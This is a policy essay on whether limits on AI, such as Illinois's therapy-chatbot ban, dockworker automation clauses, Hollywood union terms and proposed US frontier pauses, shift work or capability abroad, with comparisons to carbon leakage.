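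The advantage might not shrink this much. If a few researchers direct enormous computing power, their decisions matter more, and the firm may pay heavily to be where the best ones live. Inference Magazine also acknowledges that equipment and practical know-how will keep some work where it is, and that companies will still need managers, shareholders and access to major markets. AI employment in the Bay Area was still growing quickly in 2026, even though the area's overall technology workforce had shrunk by 6% since 2022.

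A firm that replaces staff with AI needs more chips, which makes it more dependent on the companies that own them and on the government that controls their export. AI could therefore make it easier for US developers to leave San Francisco, but no easier for them to avoid federal control. A country with talented researchers but few chips could lose the advantage of having those researchers clustered together, and would have little else to keep developers there.

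## Does limiting AI in workplaces send the work abroad?

Some laws and union contracts restrict how employers and professionals use AI, whoever built it. Whether the work then moves abroad depends mainly on whether someone there can do it for the same customer. A Chicago hospital can hire firms in Manila to answer its phones, write its software and translate its leaflets, but it needs care workers on site to help patients out of bed.

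If a rule keeps AI out of care or driving, customers may pay more or go without, but they can rarely import a substitute. Therapy used to be similar because it usually took place in a therapist's office. An app can now provide it from anywhere, so to be effective, a limit on AI therapy has to cover services offered to local patients, wherever the provider is based.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

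Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy "to the public in this State" unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to counsel clients directly, detect their emotions or produce treatment plans that no professional has approved. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Because the ban covers therapy offered to people in Illinois, it applies equally to app companies in California and Chicago, and a company can't avoid it by relocating.

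Companies responded in different ways. Ash, which markets itself as the "first AI designed for therapy", stopped people in Illinois from setting up a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). It also urged them to email their legislators. Earkick, which had called its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor", now calls it a "chatbot for self care", Newsday reports. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so new wording may let a company keep selling much the same product. Other companies told reporters they were changing nothing while they waited for the law to become clearer (Fortune, 2025).

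Ash's response was withholding, which gives people in Ohio no reason to use the app more. But Illinois residents can still have therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT, as law professor Sara Gerke points out in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*.

Suppose 100 people lose access to a therapy app. Forty turn to a general chatbot, 15 find a human therapist and 45 go without. The displacement rate is zero, because nothing has moved to another place, yet 40 people are still getting mental health advice from AI. None of these sources reports how many people made each choice, so they don't show whether the ban has reduced AI therapy or mainly changed which product people use.

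Gerke predicted that other states might follow Illinois, and by November 2026 seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). If Illinois's example persuaded even one other state, its law reduced the activity elsewhere and the displacement rate is negative. Other states chose lighter rules. Utah allows the chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data, so the same product can be legal there and illegal in Illinois (Quartz).

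### Automation on the docks

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won their limits through bargaining. The *Master Contract* is an agreement between their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). The contract covers ports from Maine to Texas until September 2030.

The ILA's longshore contract bars employers from installing equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* describes the other terms. Employers must negotiate with the union, run a 30-day demonstration and get the union's consent before introducing any new technology, and they may not cut staff or hours as a result. An arbitrator settles disputes, so the union does not have an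 absolute veto. Each yard crane must have at least one worker, and AI may not do clerical work.

A shipping line cannot escape these rules by using Charleston instead of Savannah, because the same contract covers both ports. It could use West Coast ports, where the contract bars the union from interfering with labour-saving devices, according to the employers' association there (PMA (2025)). California's ports were the first to introduce driverless vehicles to move cargo, which eliminated hundreds of jobs (Fortune (2024)).

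For most shipments, the choice of port depends more on the cargo's destination than on the rules. Suppose the limits add $50 to the cost of handling a container from Shanghai at an East Coast port. If the container is going to Atlanta, landing it in Los Angeles and sending it across the country by rail would add far more than $50. If it is going to Chicago, the two routes may cost about the same, and $50 could decide which one the shipper uses. East Coast ports therefore risk losing mainly the cargo bound for places well inland.

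FreightWaves mentions no cargo leaving because of the automation rules, but its article appeared before union members had voted on the contract. Traffic figures since then would be hard to interpret because the same contract raised wages by 62% over six years, and a three-day strike in October 2024 gave importers another reason to try other ports. The previous contract also already barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing, so comparing traffic before and after 2024 would not isolate the effect of limiting automation.

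### How imports can undercut a limit

Work that customers can import is more exposed. A limit on AI in translation, coding or call centres could send work abroad in three steps:

1. Domestic firms cannot use AI, so their costs stay high.
2. Foreign suppliers use it and cut their prices.
3. Buyers switch if the saving is larger than the cost and risk of using a foreign supplier.

Suppose a domestic agency charges $1,000 to translate a manual without AI, and a foreign agency that uses AI charges $400. A manufacturer that switches to the foreign agency and spends $200 checking the translation still saves $400. A law firm with confidential documents might stay with the domestic agency.

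A limit like this can fail to protect the jobs it was meant to protect. Suppose a country has 100 translators who handle 1,000 orders a month, and with AI, 30 translators could handle all of them. The government bans AI translation to save the other 70 jobs. If 600 orders go abroad, the remaining 400 employ 40 translators, which is 10 more than if the government had allowed AI. If 800 go abroad, only 20 translators keep their jobs, which is 10 fewer. The ban protects jobs only if

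share of orders that stay > share of jobs that would survive AI

In this example, at least 30% of the orders have to stay. The threshold would be higher if cheaper translation led customers to order more, because more translators would then keep their jobs without a ban. Without a ban, domestic agencies would have used AI for all 1,000 orders, so the displacement rate for AI translation is 60% in the first case and 80% in the second.

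AI can also bring work back. Chen (2025), in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, notes that automation may reduce companies' incentive to send production and services abroad. A bank that moved its call centre to the Philippines to save on wages might replace it with an AI system run at home. If its home country bans such systems, the bank may keep the work in the Philippines. The home country then misses out on activity it would have gained, although no firm has left.

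### AI rules in film and television

Visual effects and other post-production should be easy to import, because studios can send the files online. *AI Policy and its Impacts on the Screen Sector Across the Globe* (Moretto, Dedman and colleagues, 2026) uses documents and 24 interviews to compare AI rules in Australia, California, Canada and France, but it does not measure whether the rules caused any work to move.

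Some of the strictest limits come from the contracts that ended the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The writers' contract bars studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. Studios must also tell writers when material the studio provides contains AI output. The actors' contract requires consent and fair pay for digital replicas.

These terms mostly protect writers and actors, whom a studio cannot easily replace with a foreign supplier. They do much less to stop an effects company from using AI for routine jobs such as rotoscoping (tracing an actor frame by frame to separate them from the background). The film work that is easiest to move abroad therefore faces the fewest union limits on AI.

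A studio would not avoid the rules on replicas by hiring actors in Canada, because the Canadian performers' union, ACTRA, has won similar terms for 2025 to 2027. The laws differed more than the union contracts when Moretto and colleagues wrote:

| Place | Main AI rules affecting film and television | Whom they mainly restrict |
|---|---|---|
| California | Consent for digital replicas, including those of dead celebrities; disclosure of training data | Producers who use replicas; AI developers |
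| Canada | No AI law; ACTRA's contract requires consent and pay for AI versions of performances | Producers bound by the contract |
| France | EU AI Act; copyright only for human authors | AI providers; producers who want to own AI-made material |
| Australia | No AI law; no copyright exception for data mining | AI developers |

None of these rules bans effects companies from using AI altogether, so they give companies little reason to move. A company also can't easily avoid copyright rules by working abroad. Canada's copyright office registered a work with an AI system as co-author, but the United States refused to register the same work. A studio that generated a film in Toronto could not rely on a Canadian registration to protect it in American cinemas.

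Moretto and colleagues attribute California's recent decline in production to strikes, high costs, studio cutbacks, wildfires and better subsidies elsewhere. They do not blame the state's AI laws, most of which are too recent to have caused much of the decline.

The 2023 strikes offer some evidence that foreign producers don't simply take over the work Hollywood stops doing. The strikes, which were partly over AI, halted American production for nearly five months. Yet the film and television industry's contribution to Canada's economy fell by 18.5%, and the jobs it supported by 22.2%. Moretto and colleagues attribute both declines to the strikes. Global studios and streaming companies provide more than half of the investment in Canadian production, and many of their projects need American writers and actors. A permanent limit on AI could have a different effect, because studios would have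 years to find replacements instead of waiting a few months for a strike to end.

Governments have also begun to adjust their film subsidies for AI. After industry lobbying, Britain's tax authority changed a tax credit to cover generative AI costs in visual effects. Moretto and colleagues say this avoids putting Britain at a competitive disadvantage. Companies in Australia want a similar change to the post-production subsidy.

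Whether a subsidy covers AI tools could matter more than the laws in the table. Suppose a company spends £1 million on visual effects, including £200,000 on AI tools, and a government refunds 30% of eligible costs. Excluding the AI tools would cost the company £60,000, or 6% of its budget. Estimates from film shoots suggest that 0.25 to 2.2% of activity moves for each percentage point of cost, so 1.5 to 13% of the work would move. Effects work might respond more strongly, because no crew has to travel. But Britain's decision is evidence that companies lobbied successfully, not that work had already left.

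### What a government can do about imports made with AI

A government could extend its limit to imports by banning AI-made services, taxing them or requiring labels on them, so that foreign suppliers gain no advantage from using AI. To enforce any of these measures, it would need to know how a supplier had done the work. An inspector can visit a call centre at home, but cannot tell from a finished translation whether someone abroad wrote it or only corrected a machine's draft. The government would have to rely on suppliers' records and occasional audits.

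It would also have to follow the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Chen argues that these rules prohibit many trade measures that would protect workers from AI, and leave the legality of others uncertain. Under the WTO's services agreement, a country that has promised to open a sector fully generally may not limit the number of foreign suppliers or treat them worse than its own. It has more freedom in sectors it never promised to open.

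A ban on AI that applied to domestic and foreign firms alike would be easier to defend, but it might still break WTO rules. In 2005, the WTO's appeals body ruled on Antigua and Barbuda's complaint against American online gambling laws. It treated a ban on supplying bets remotely as a quota of zero, in a sector the United States had promised to open. A government could reply that a ban on AI restricts how firms work, not how many firms may sell. But Chen notes that the WTO's services agreement presumes technological neutrality, so a complainant could argue that translation is the same service whether a person or an AI does it.

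The agreement has exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals or health, but none for protecting jobs. If another country challenged Illinois's ban on AI therapy, the United States could argue that the ban protects patients. The governor made that argument slightly harder when he said, in a statement quoted by AEI, a think tank, that the law would also protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

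WTO rules let a country temporarily restrict imports of a good when a surge in them seriously harms a domestic industry. These rules apply to one product at a time, so they suit a sudden surge of cheap steel better than a technology that affects many industries at once. Chen proposes a special AI safeguard that would cover both goods and services and treat job losses alone as sufficient harm. WTO members would have to agree to it.

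Subsidies are probably the safest option under current law, because the WTO's subsidy agreement covers only goods. A government has more room to pay companies for employing human translators or effects artists than to ban imports made with AI, provided that it keeps any promise to treat foreign-owned firms equally. But subsidies could be expensive. In the translation example, the government would have to pay about $400 per manual to keep the manufacturer from switching to the foreign agency, and more whenever AI lowered that agency's price.

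## Would foreign rivals replace what one country stops at the frontier?

A ban on AI translation can send orders abroad even if no translators move. A pause on building the most advanced AI models could help foreign developers in much the same way. If the United States stopped this work, China would gain ground if its developers kept working, even if no American companies moved there. The US government could probably stop any companies that tried to move.

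People who warn that "China wins" are usually predicting rival expansion. They may mean that Chinese developers will reach the level at which the Americans stopped, as they would have done anyway, or that they will advance faster because the Americans stopped. Only the faster advance counts as displacement.

### Catching up and speeding up

Suppose American models score 100 points on some measure of capability and Chinese models score 92, and both normally gain one point a month. China is then eight months behind. If the US pauses for 12 months, American models end the year at 100 instead of 112.

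| How Chinese developers respond | Their score after 12 months | Difference from no pause | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep their usual pace | 104 | 0 | 0% |
| They attract more staff and money, and advance 25% faster | 107 | +3 | 25% |
| They slow to half pace after passing 100, with nothing better to copy | 102 | −2 | −17% |

China overtakes the US in every row, even when the displacement rate is zero or negative. That may be the main concern for people worried about military advantage, but people who think any sufficiently advanced model would be dangerous have more reason to ask how soon anyone will build one.

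Suppose the danger begins at 106 points. Without a pause, the US reaches that level in six months. With the 12-month pause, China reaches it first, in 14 months, if it keeps its usual pace. The pause therefore delays the danger by only eight months, the length of the American lead. As long as the rival's pace doesn't change, a pause by the leader delays the danger by the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

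If Chinese developers speed up by 25%, they reach 106 in about 11 months, and the pause delays that milestone by five months. If they slow down after passing 100, they need 20 months. The US resumes work and gets there first, in 18 months, so the delay is the full 12 months. The case for pausing alone therefore depends on how long the lead is and how fast the rival moves once it has nobody to follow.

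### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may reach nine months as the US restricts chips and the copying of its models.

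The lead looks much smaller on other measures. According to Business Today, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the difference at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

Scores like these depend heavily on the difficulty of the tests. In late October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, real software engineering and scientific research tasks to its index. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth in the world on the old version to 12th on the new one. It scored 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Qi thinks there may have been a gap that earlier tests didn't detect. That seems likely,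 because long, difficult tasks are closer to what companies now want from these models.

Converting scores into months of lag adds another uncertainty. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an earlier American model's exactly, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50 in October, and American models scored 48 in January and 53 in May. China is nine months behind if a researcher counts from the weaker American model and five months behind if they count from the stronger one. Fitting a smooth line through each country's results avoids this choice but hides sudden jumps.

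The American advantage in computing is larger and easier to see. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This compares only two sites, but it suggests that a Chinese developer would find it hard to match the largest American training runs.

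Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely. A rival that cannot get chips has little room to expand, even if an American pause leaves a lot of demand unmet.

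### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If so, the gap should be widening steadily. One reason it hasn't may be that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, as the think tank Brookings describes. Another may be that they learn from American models.

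Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder. A US official told Reuters in November that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

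American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. They would have little reason to do this if Chinese models were only poor copies of American ones. But their doing so doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without American ones to learn from.

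tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing, talent and data, and a part that comes from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. American developers' progress helps to sustain the second part but not the first.

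Estimates of the second part are rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that smuggled chips and stolen advances keep China one to two years behind instead of four to five. Anthropic says the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and preventing distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from these measures, but even the low end of its range exceeds the average gap since 2023.

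An American pause could also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal than if American progress had continued. The slowdown would be delayed, though, because a developer eight months behind can still learn from existing models. A six-month pause might therefore not slow it at all.

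A pause would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. Parrack argues that the lead is of little use if another country can steal the files overnight, and that American laboratories are not on course to stop a determined government without help. But better security would slow China whether or not the US paused, so it should count as a benefit of the pause only if companies would otherwise be too rushed to improve it.

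A pause could also speed up Chinese AI development. Customers might switch to Chinese models, and the revenue would pay for more research. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders, so engineers who wanted to keep working at the frontier would have several possible employers in China. If American companies bought fewer chips, chips might also become cheaper and easier for others to get. Export controls would limit the effect on chips, and a pause that let American companies keep serving customers would limit the switch to Chinese models.

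### What a six-week delay by one company achieves

Anthropic has tried a small version of a pause. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (announcement reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

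The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a six-week delay would make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model gives a median delay in their arrival of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

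The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. During the six weeks, its staff can test new methods on smaller models and improve existing models with further training. When pretraining starts in January, they may have a better plan than they had in November, which would recover much of the lost time. A company that stopped all work on capabilities for six weeks would lose more.

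A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it applies repeatedly. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, so during that time it can't use its best model to build the next one. Lifland estimates that if this continued while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

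Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks may matter a great deal to Anthropic's position without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. OpenAI and Google don't have to wait for Anthropic. If a competitor is two months behind and keeps its usual pace, a pause by Anthropic alone can delay the frontier by at most two months. A national limit would also bind those competitors, so the relevant lead would be the US lead over China.

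### What a national slowdown might achieve

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe several ways for the US government to slow all its developers at once. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing to serve customers. A milder version would reserve at least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving at most 5% for secret work on capabilities. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.

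Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing that companies spend on improving capabilities. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a company initially spends 64% of its computing on this work, so the cap would cut that share by about three quarters. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

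A year is also the top of Amodei's range for the American lead, so China might catch up before the year ended. Parrack replies that the US has enough computing power to take this risk. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the US has 9. If the 15% cap applied to all 9, American companies would still have 1.35 units for capabilities research, more than China's total. But several competing laboratories would share those units and might repeat one another's experiments.

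Even if the two countries had equally good models, the US could run far more copies of them. If China put half of its unit into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack argues that this advantage would give the US many more AI workers in the economy and enough AI defenders to outnumber any attackers.

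Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing when American companies could not. If the leading American developer had a quarter of its country's computing, its advantage over a single project with all of China's would be 2.25 to one, not nine to one. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing, as Parrack's figures for individual companies imply, the American developer would be about 1.5 times as fast. That is a much narrower lead, and it would disappear if export controls failed.

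### The warning about China and the replies to it

Critics of a slowdown tend to focus on protecting America's lead over China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes this case and endorses President Trump's view of AI as a contest to win. Amodei has accepted part of it. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years, then spending six months of it on safety.

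The US has not built up such a lead. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead, spending six months on safety would use up half or all of that lead. Amodei has nevertheless moved towards slowing down, because he thinks AI began improving much faster in the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he suggests that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

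Abiri rejects the warning on different grounds in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers down considerably, and if being faster makes the country safer. He doubts all three. He argues that a country would gain only a brief advantage by giving up its safeguards, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also warns that faster development would make countries less safe by spreading tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would eventually lead them to deploy systems they cannot control.

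This argument supports keeping ordinary safety rules more than it supports a pause. A testing requirement may delay a developer only slightly, but a pause is meant to cause delay, so the claim that rules barely slow anyone down doesn't support a pause. Rapid catch-up also weakens the case for a pause, because a lead that disappears within months allows only a short pause before rivals catch up. The 2% figure may reflect tests that had become too easy, as the change in Artificial Analysis's ranking suggests.

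China also restricts its own AI developers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the public to control what their models produce. Services capable of influencing public opinion also need a security assessment, and their providers must register their algorithms with the government. Chinese developers therefore bear some compliance costs that American developers don't. But the measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a more powerful model while the US paused.

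*America First* questions whether China could overtake the US. If only one country can produce a frontier model, that country may be able to slow down without anyone else's agreement. This argument would be convincing if Chinese progress depended mostly on American models. But if much of that progress is homegrown, China will eventually overtake a leading country that stops advancing.

### The proposals now before the United States

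Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it, and Casar's priorities for the next session now include a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

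A ban with no end date would outlast any plausible American lead. If Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the ban would delay the most dangerous systems by about the length of that lead, probably less than a year. Access to the American market would give the US little leverage over a superintelligent system that China used only at home. The bill would achieve much more if it also slowed Chinese progress or led China to adopt a similar ban.

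Amodei opposes a ban of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He also wants companies to have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

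Lifland estimates that this waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Both delays are shorter than a lead of 6 to 12 months, so the US would probably stay ahead even if China did not slow down. The proposal is less likely than a ban to lose the US its lead, but it would also delay automation less.

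OpenAI has suggested that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but prefer other methods, because companies could build very capable models that score badly on perplexity. A Chinese company that had not joined the agreement could also ignore it.

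Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so the US needs an agreement with China. He would have the US pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project wants the two countries to temporarily pause frontier research together.

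Under such an agreement, each government would need ways to check what the other's developers were doing. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US use its existing AI talks with China to prepare these checks and to develop joint guidelines for rapid advances in capability. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he would keep export controls in place during negotiations.

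## How much displacement should a government expect from a given AI limit?

Film shoots, labour rules, Bitcoin mining and startups responded to limits and costs so differently that no single displacement rate fits every AI limit. A government can still make a rough estimate in advance, in five steps:

1. Added cost: divide what the limit costs a typical firm each year, including the cost of any delay, by the firm's total costs. A $2 million testing duty for a firm that spends $100 million adds 2%.
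2. Mobility: multiply by the share of activity that moves for each percentage point of cost. Film production suggests 0.25 to 2.2%, so a 2% cost increase moves about 0.5 to 4.4% of the activity. Work that travels as a computer file may exceed this range, and work that must happen near the customer may fall below it.
3. Territory or customer: if the limit is market-based, a firm that moves still has to comply. Count only the activity that could do without the home market, at least at first.
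4. Cluster: compare the added cost with what firms gain from their location. A laboratory with a 10% advantage will probably absorb a 2% cost, but a new project may not have that advantage yet.
5. Rivals: add any growth of foreign competitors that the limit causes, even if no firm moves.

Suppose a country has 1,000 units of some AI activity and a limit adds 2% to its cost. Twenty-five units move abroad, 15 end, and foreign rivals grow by 5 units more than they otherwise would. The country has lost 40 units, or 4% of the activity, and other countries have gained 30, so the displacement rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. A government needs both percentages, because an opponent could quote the 75% alone as proof that the limit failed.

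These steps suit limits that add a modest cost. The effect of a ban or a pause can't be expressed as a percentage increase in cost, so the estimate has to start from how many projects or customers could go elsewhere.

### Carbon leakage in models and in practice

Climate policy offers an outside check. Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere that a climate policy causes. Economists usually express it as a percentage of the cut at home, which makes it a displacement rate for emissions. Most carbon prices also apply only within the jurisdiction that sets them. A German steelworks has to pay for the carbon dioxide it emits, and until recently an Indian one could sell to the same customers without paying.

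*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes in which a government caps emissions and firms trade permits. In 25 modelling studies, the leakage rate ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage* (Caron, 2022) put the average for whole economies at 10 to 30%, and concluded that this was too low to be an argument against climate policy.

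Some models give much higher leakage rates. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimated about 70% for a carbon tax in Denmark alone. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) found rates as high as 130% in a model where a few large firms with economies of scale dominate energy-intensive industries. At that rate, limits in rich countries would raise global emissions.

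Leakage falls as more countries take part. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the modelled rate by almost 5 percentage points. One study in their review estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

Researchers who measured leakage after governments tightened climate policies mostly found lower rates. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) covers manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3%, but much higher rates in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals raised the mean to 14%. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, estimates that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the emission cuts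 at cement and steel plants.

Companies also don't seem to have shifted much production between their own sites. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked where multinationals emitted carbon between 2007 and 2014 and, according to Chen and colleagues, found no significant leakage from the EU's carbon market within those firms. In Japan, firms that Tokyo and Saitama regulated also cut emissions at their unregulated sites, so displacement was negative.

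The results for new investment are different. Chen and colleagues pooled four studies and found that carbon markets significantly shifted investment towards unregulated places. In China's regional pilot schemes, this happened within about four years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) studies how carbon prices affect where firms place new capacity in Europe. An earlier version found some leakage in polluting industries but only a small effect overall.

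Under a carbon market in the north-eastern United States, power companies also imported more electricity from gas plants in neighbouring states. Two modelling studies in the review estimated leakage from US regional schemes at 42% and 45%. These estimates fit the general suspicion that a state or province loses more activity than a country does, because its firms can leave without crossing a national border.

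### Why the models predict more

Past climate policies were mild, and governments shielded the industries most likely to leave. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (Umweltbundesamt, 2026), from Germany's environment agency, attributes the limited evidence of leakage to low carbon prices and to protective measures. Under the EU's emissions trading scheme, vulnerable industries received many of their permits free. Because carbon prices had varied so little, Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, estimated leakage from changes in energy prices and concluded that it could be larger than earlier estimates suggested.

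Many models also include an effect that studies of individual firms can't detect. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more, even if no factory moves. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) found that this effect usually outweighs leakage through lost competitiveness. Similarly, if a large country bought fewer AI chips and chipmakers cut their prices, other countries could buy more.

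Businesses also face obstacles that a simple comparison of costs leaves out. Owners can't easily move a steelworks, and carbon prices have been small compared with other barriers to trade. But many of the models assume that capital cannot move between countries, so they understate displacement through investment.

Some dispute that observed leakage is small. An analysis on VoxEU found that heavily polluting activities grew outside the EU while emissions from regulated industries fell inside it. In such studies, it is hard to separate the effect of a carbon price from that of Asian industrial growth over the same years.

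Existing AI rules resemble the early carbon prices. The EU has postponed many of its duties for high-risk systems, and Colorado delayed its AI law before companies had to comply. The small number of departures so far is therefore weak evidence about how many a strict, enforced limit would cause. The carbon studies also suggest watching where companies put new projects, since new projects respond sooner than existing plants do.

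### Charging imports at the border

The EU has tried to reduce leakage by extending its carbon price to imports. Under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, importers of steel, cement and several other products pay for the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This turns a rule about what is made in the EU into something close to a rule about what is sold there. The AI equivalent would be a ban on selling models whose training did not meet the home country's rules, wherever they were trained.

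Border charges seem to reduce leakage but not eliminate it. Chen and colleagues found that border charges and similar measures lower modelled leakage rates by about 9 percentage points. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, modelled steel and aluminium plants around the world. In their model, carbon prices in the EU and Britain raised emissions elsewhere, and a border charge cut that increase by roughly a third. Foreign producers avoided part of the charge by selling more of their output in other markets.

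There are early signs of this in India. Vriz, Taschini and colleagues (2026) found in *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India* that high-emission steel firms sold significantly less to the EU once importers had to report emissions, while low-emission firms maintained their exports. If the high-emission firms sold the same steel elsewhere, Europe's imports became cleaner without any fall in India's emissions. Importers have had to pay the carbon charge only since January 2026, and analysts at S&P Global (2026) thought that month that it was too early to see its effect on trade.

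Clausing and colleagues also found that the charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. Exporters in those countries have to pay either way, so a government that adopts its own carbon price collects money that would otherwise go to Europe. An AI sales ban could have a similar effect if it exempted models that had passed equivalent tests in their home country.

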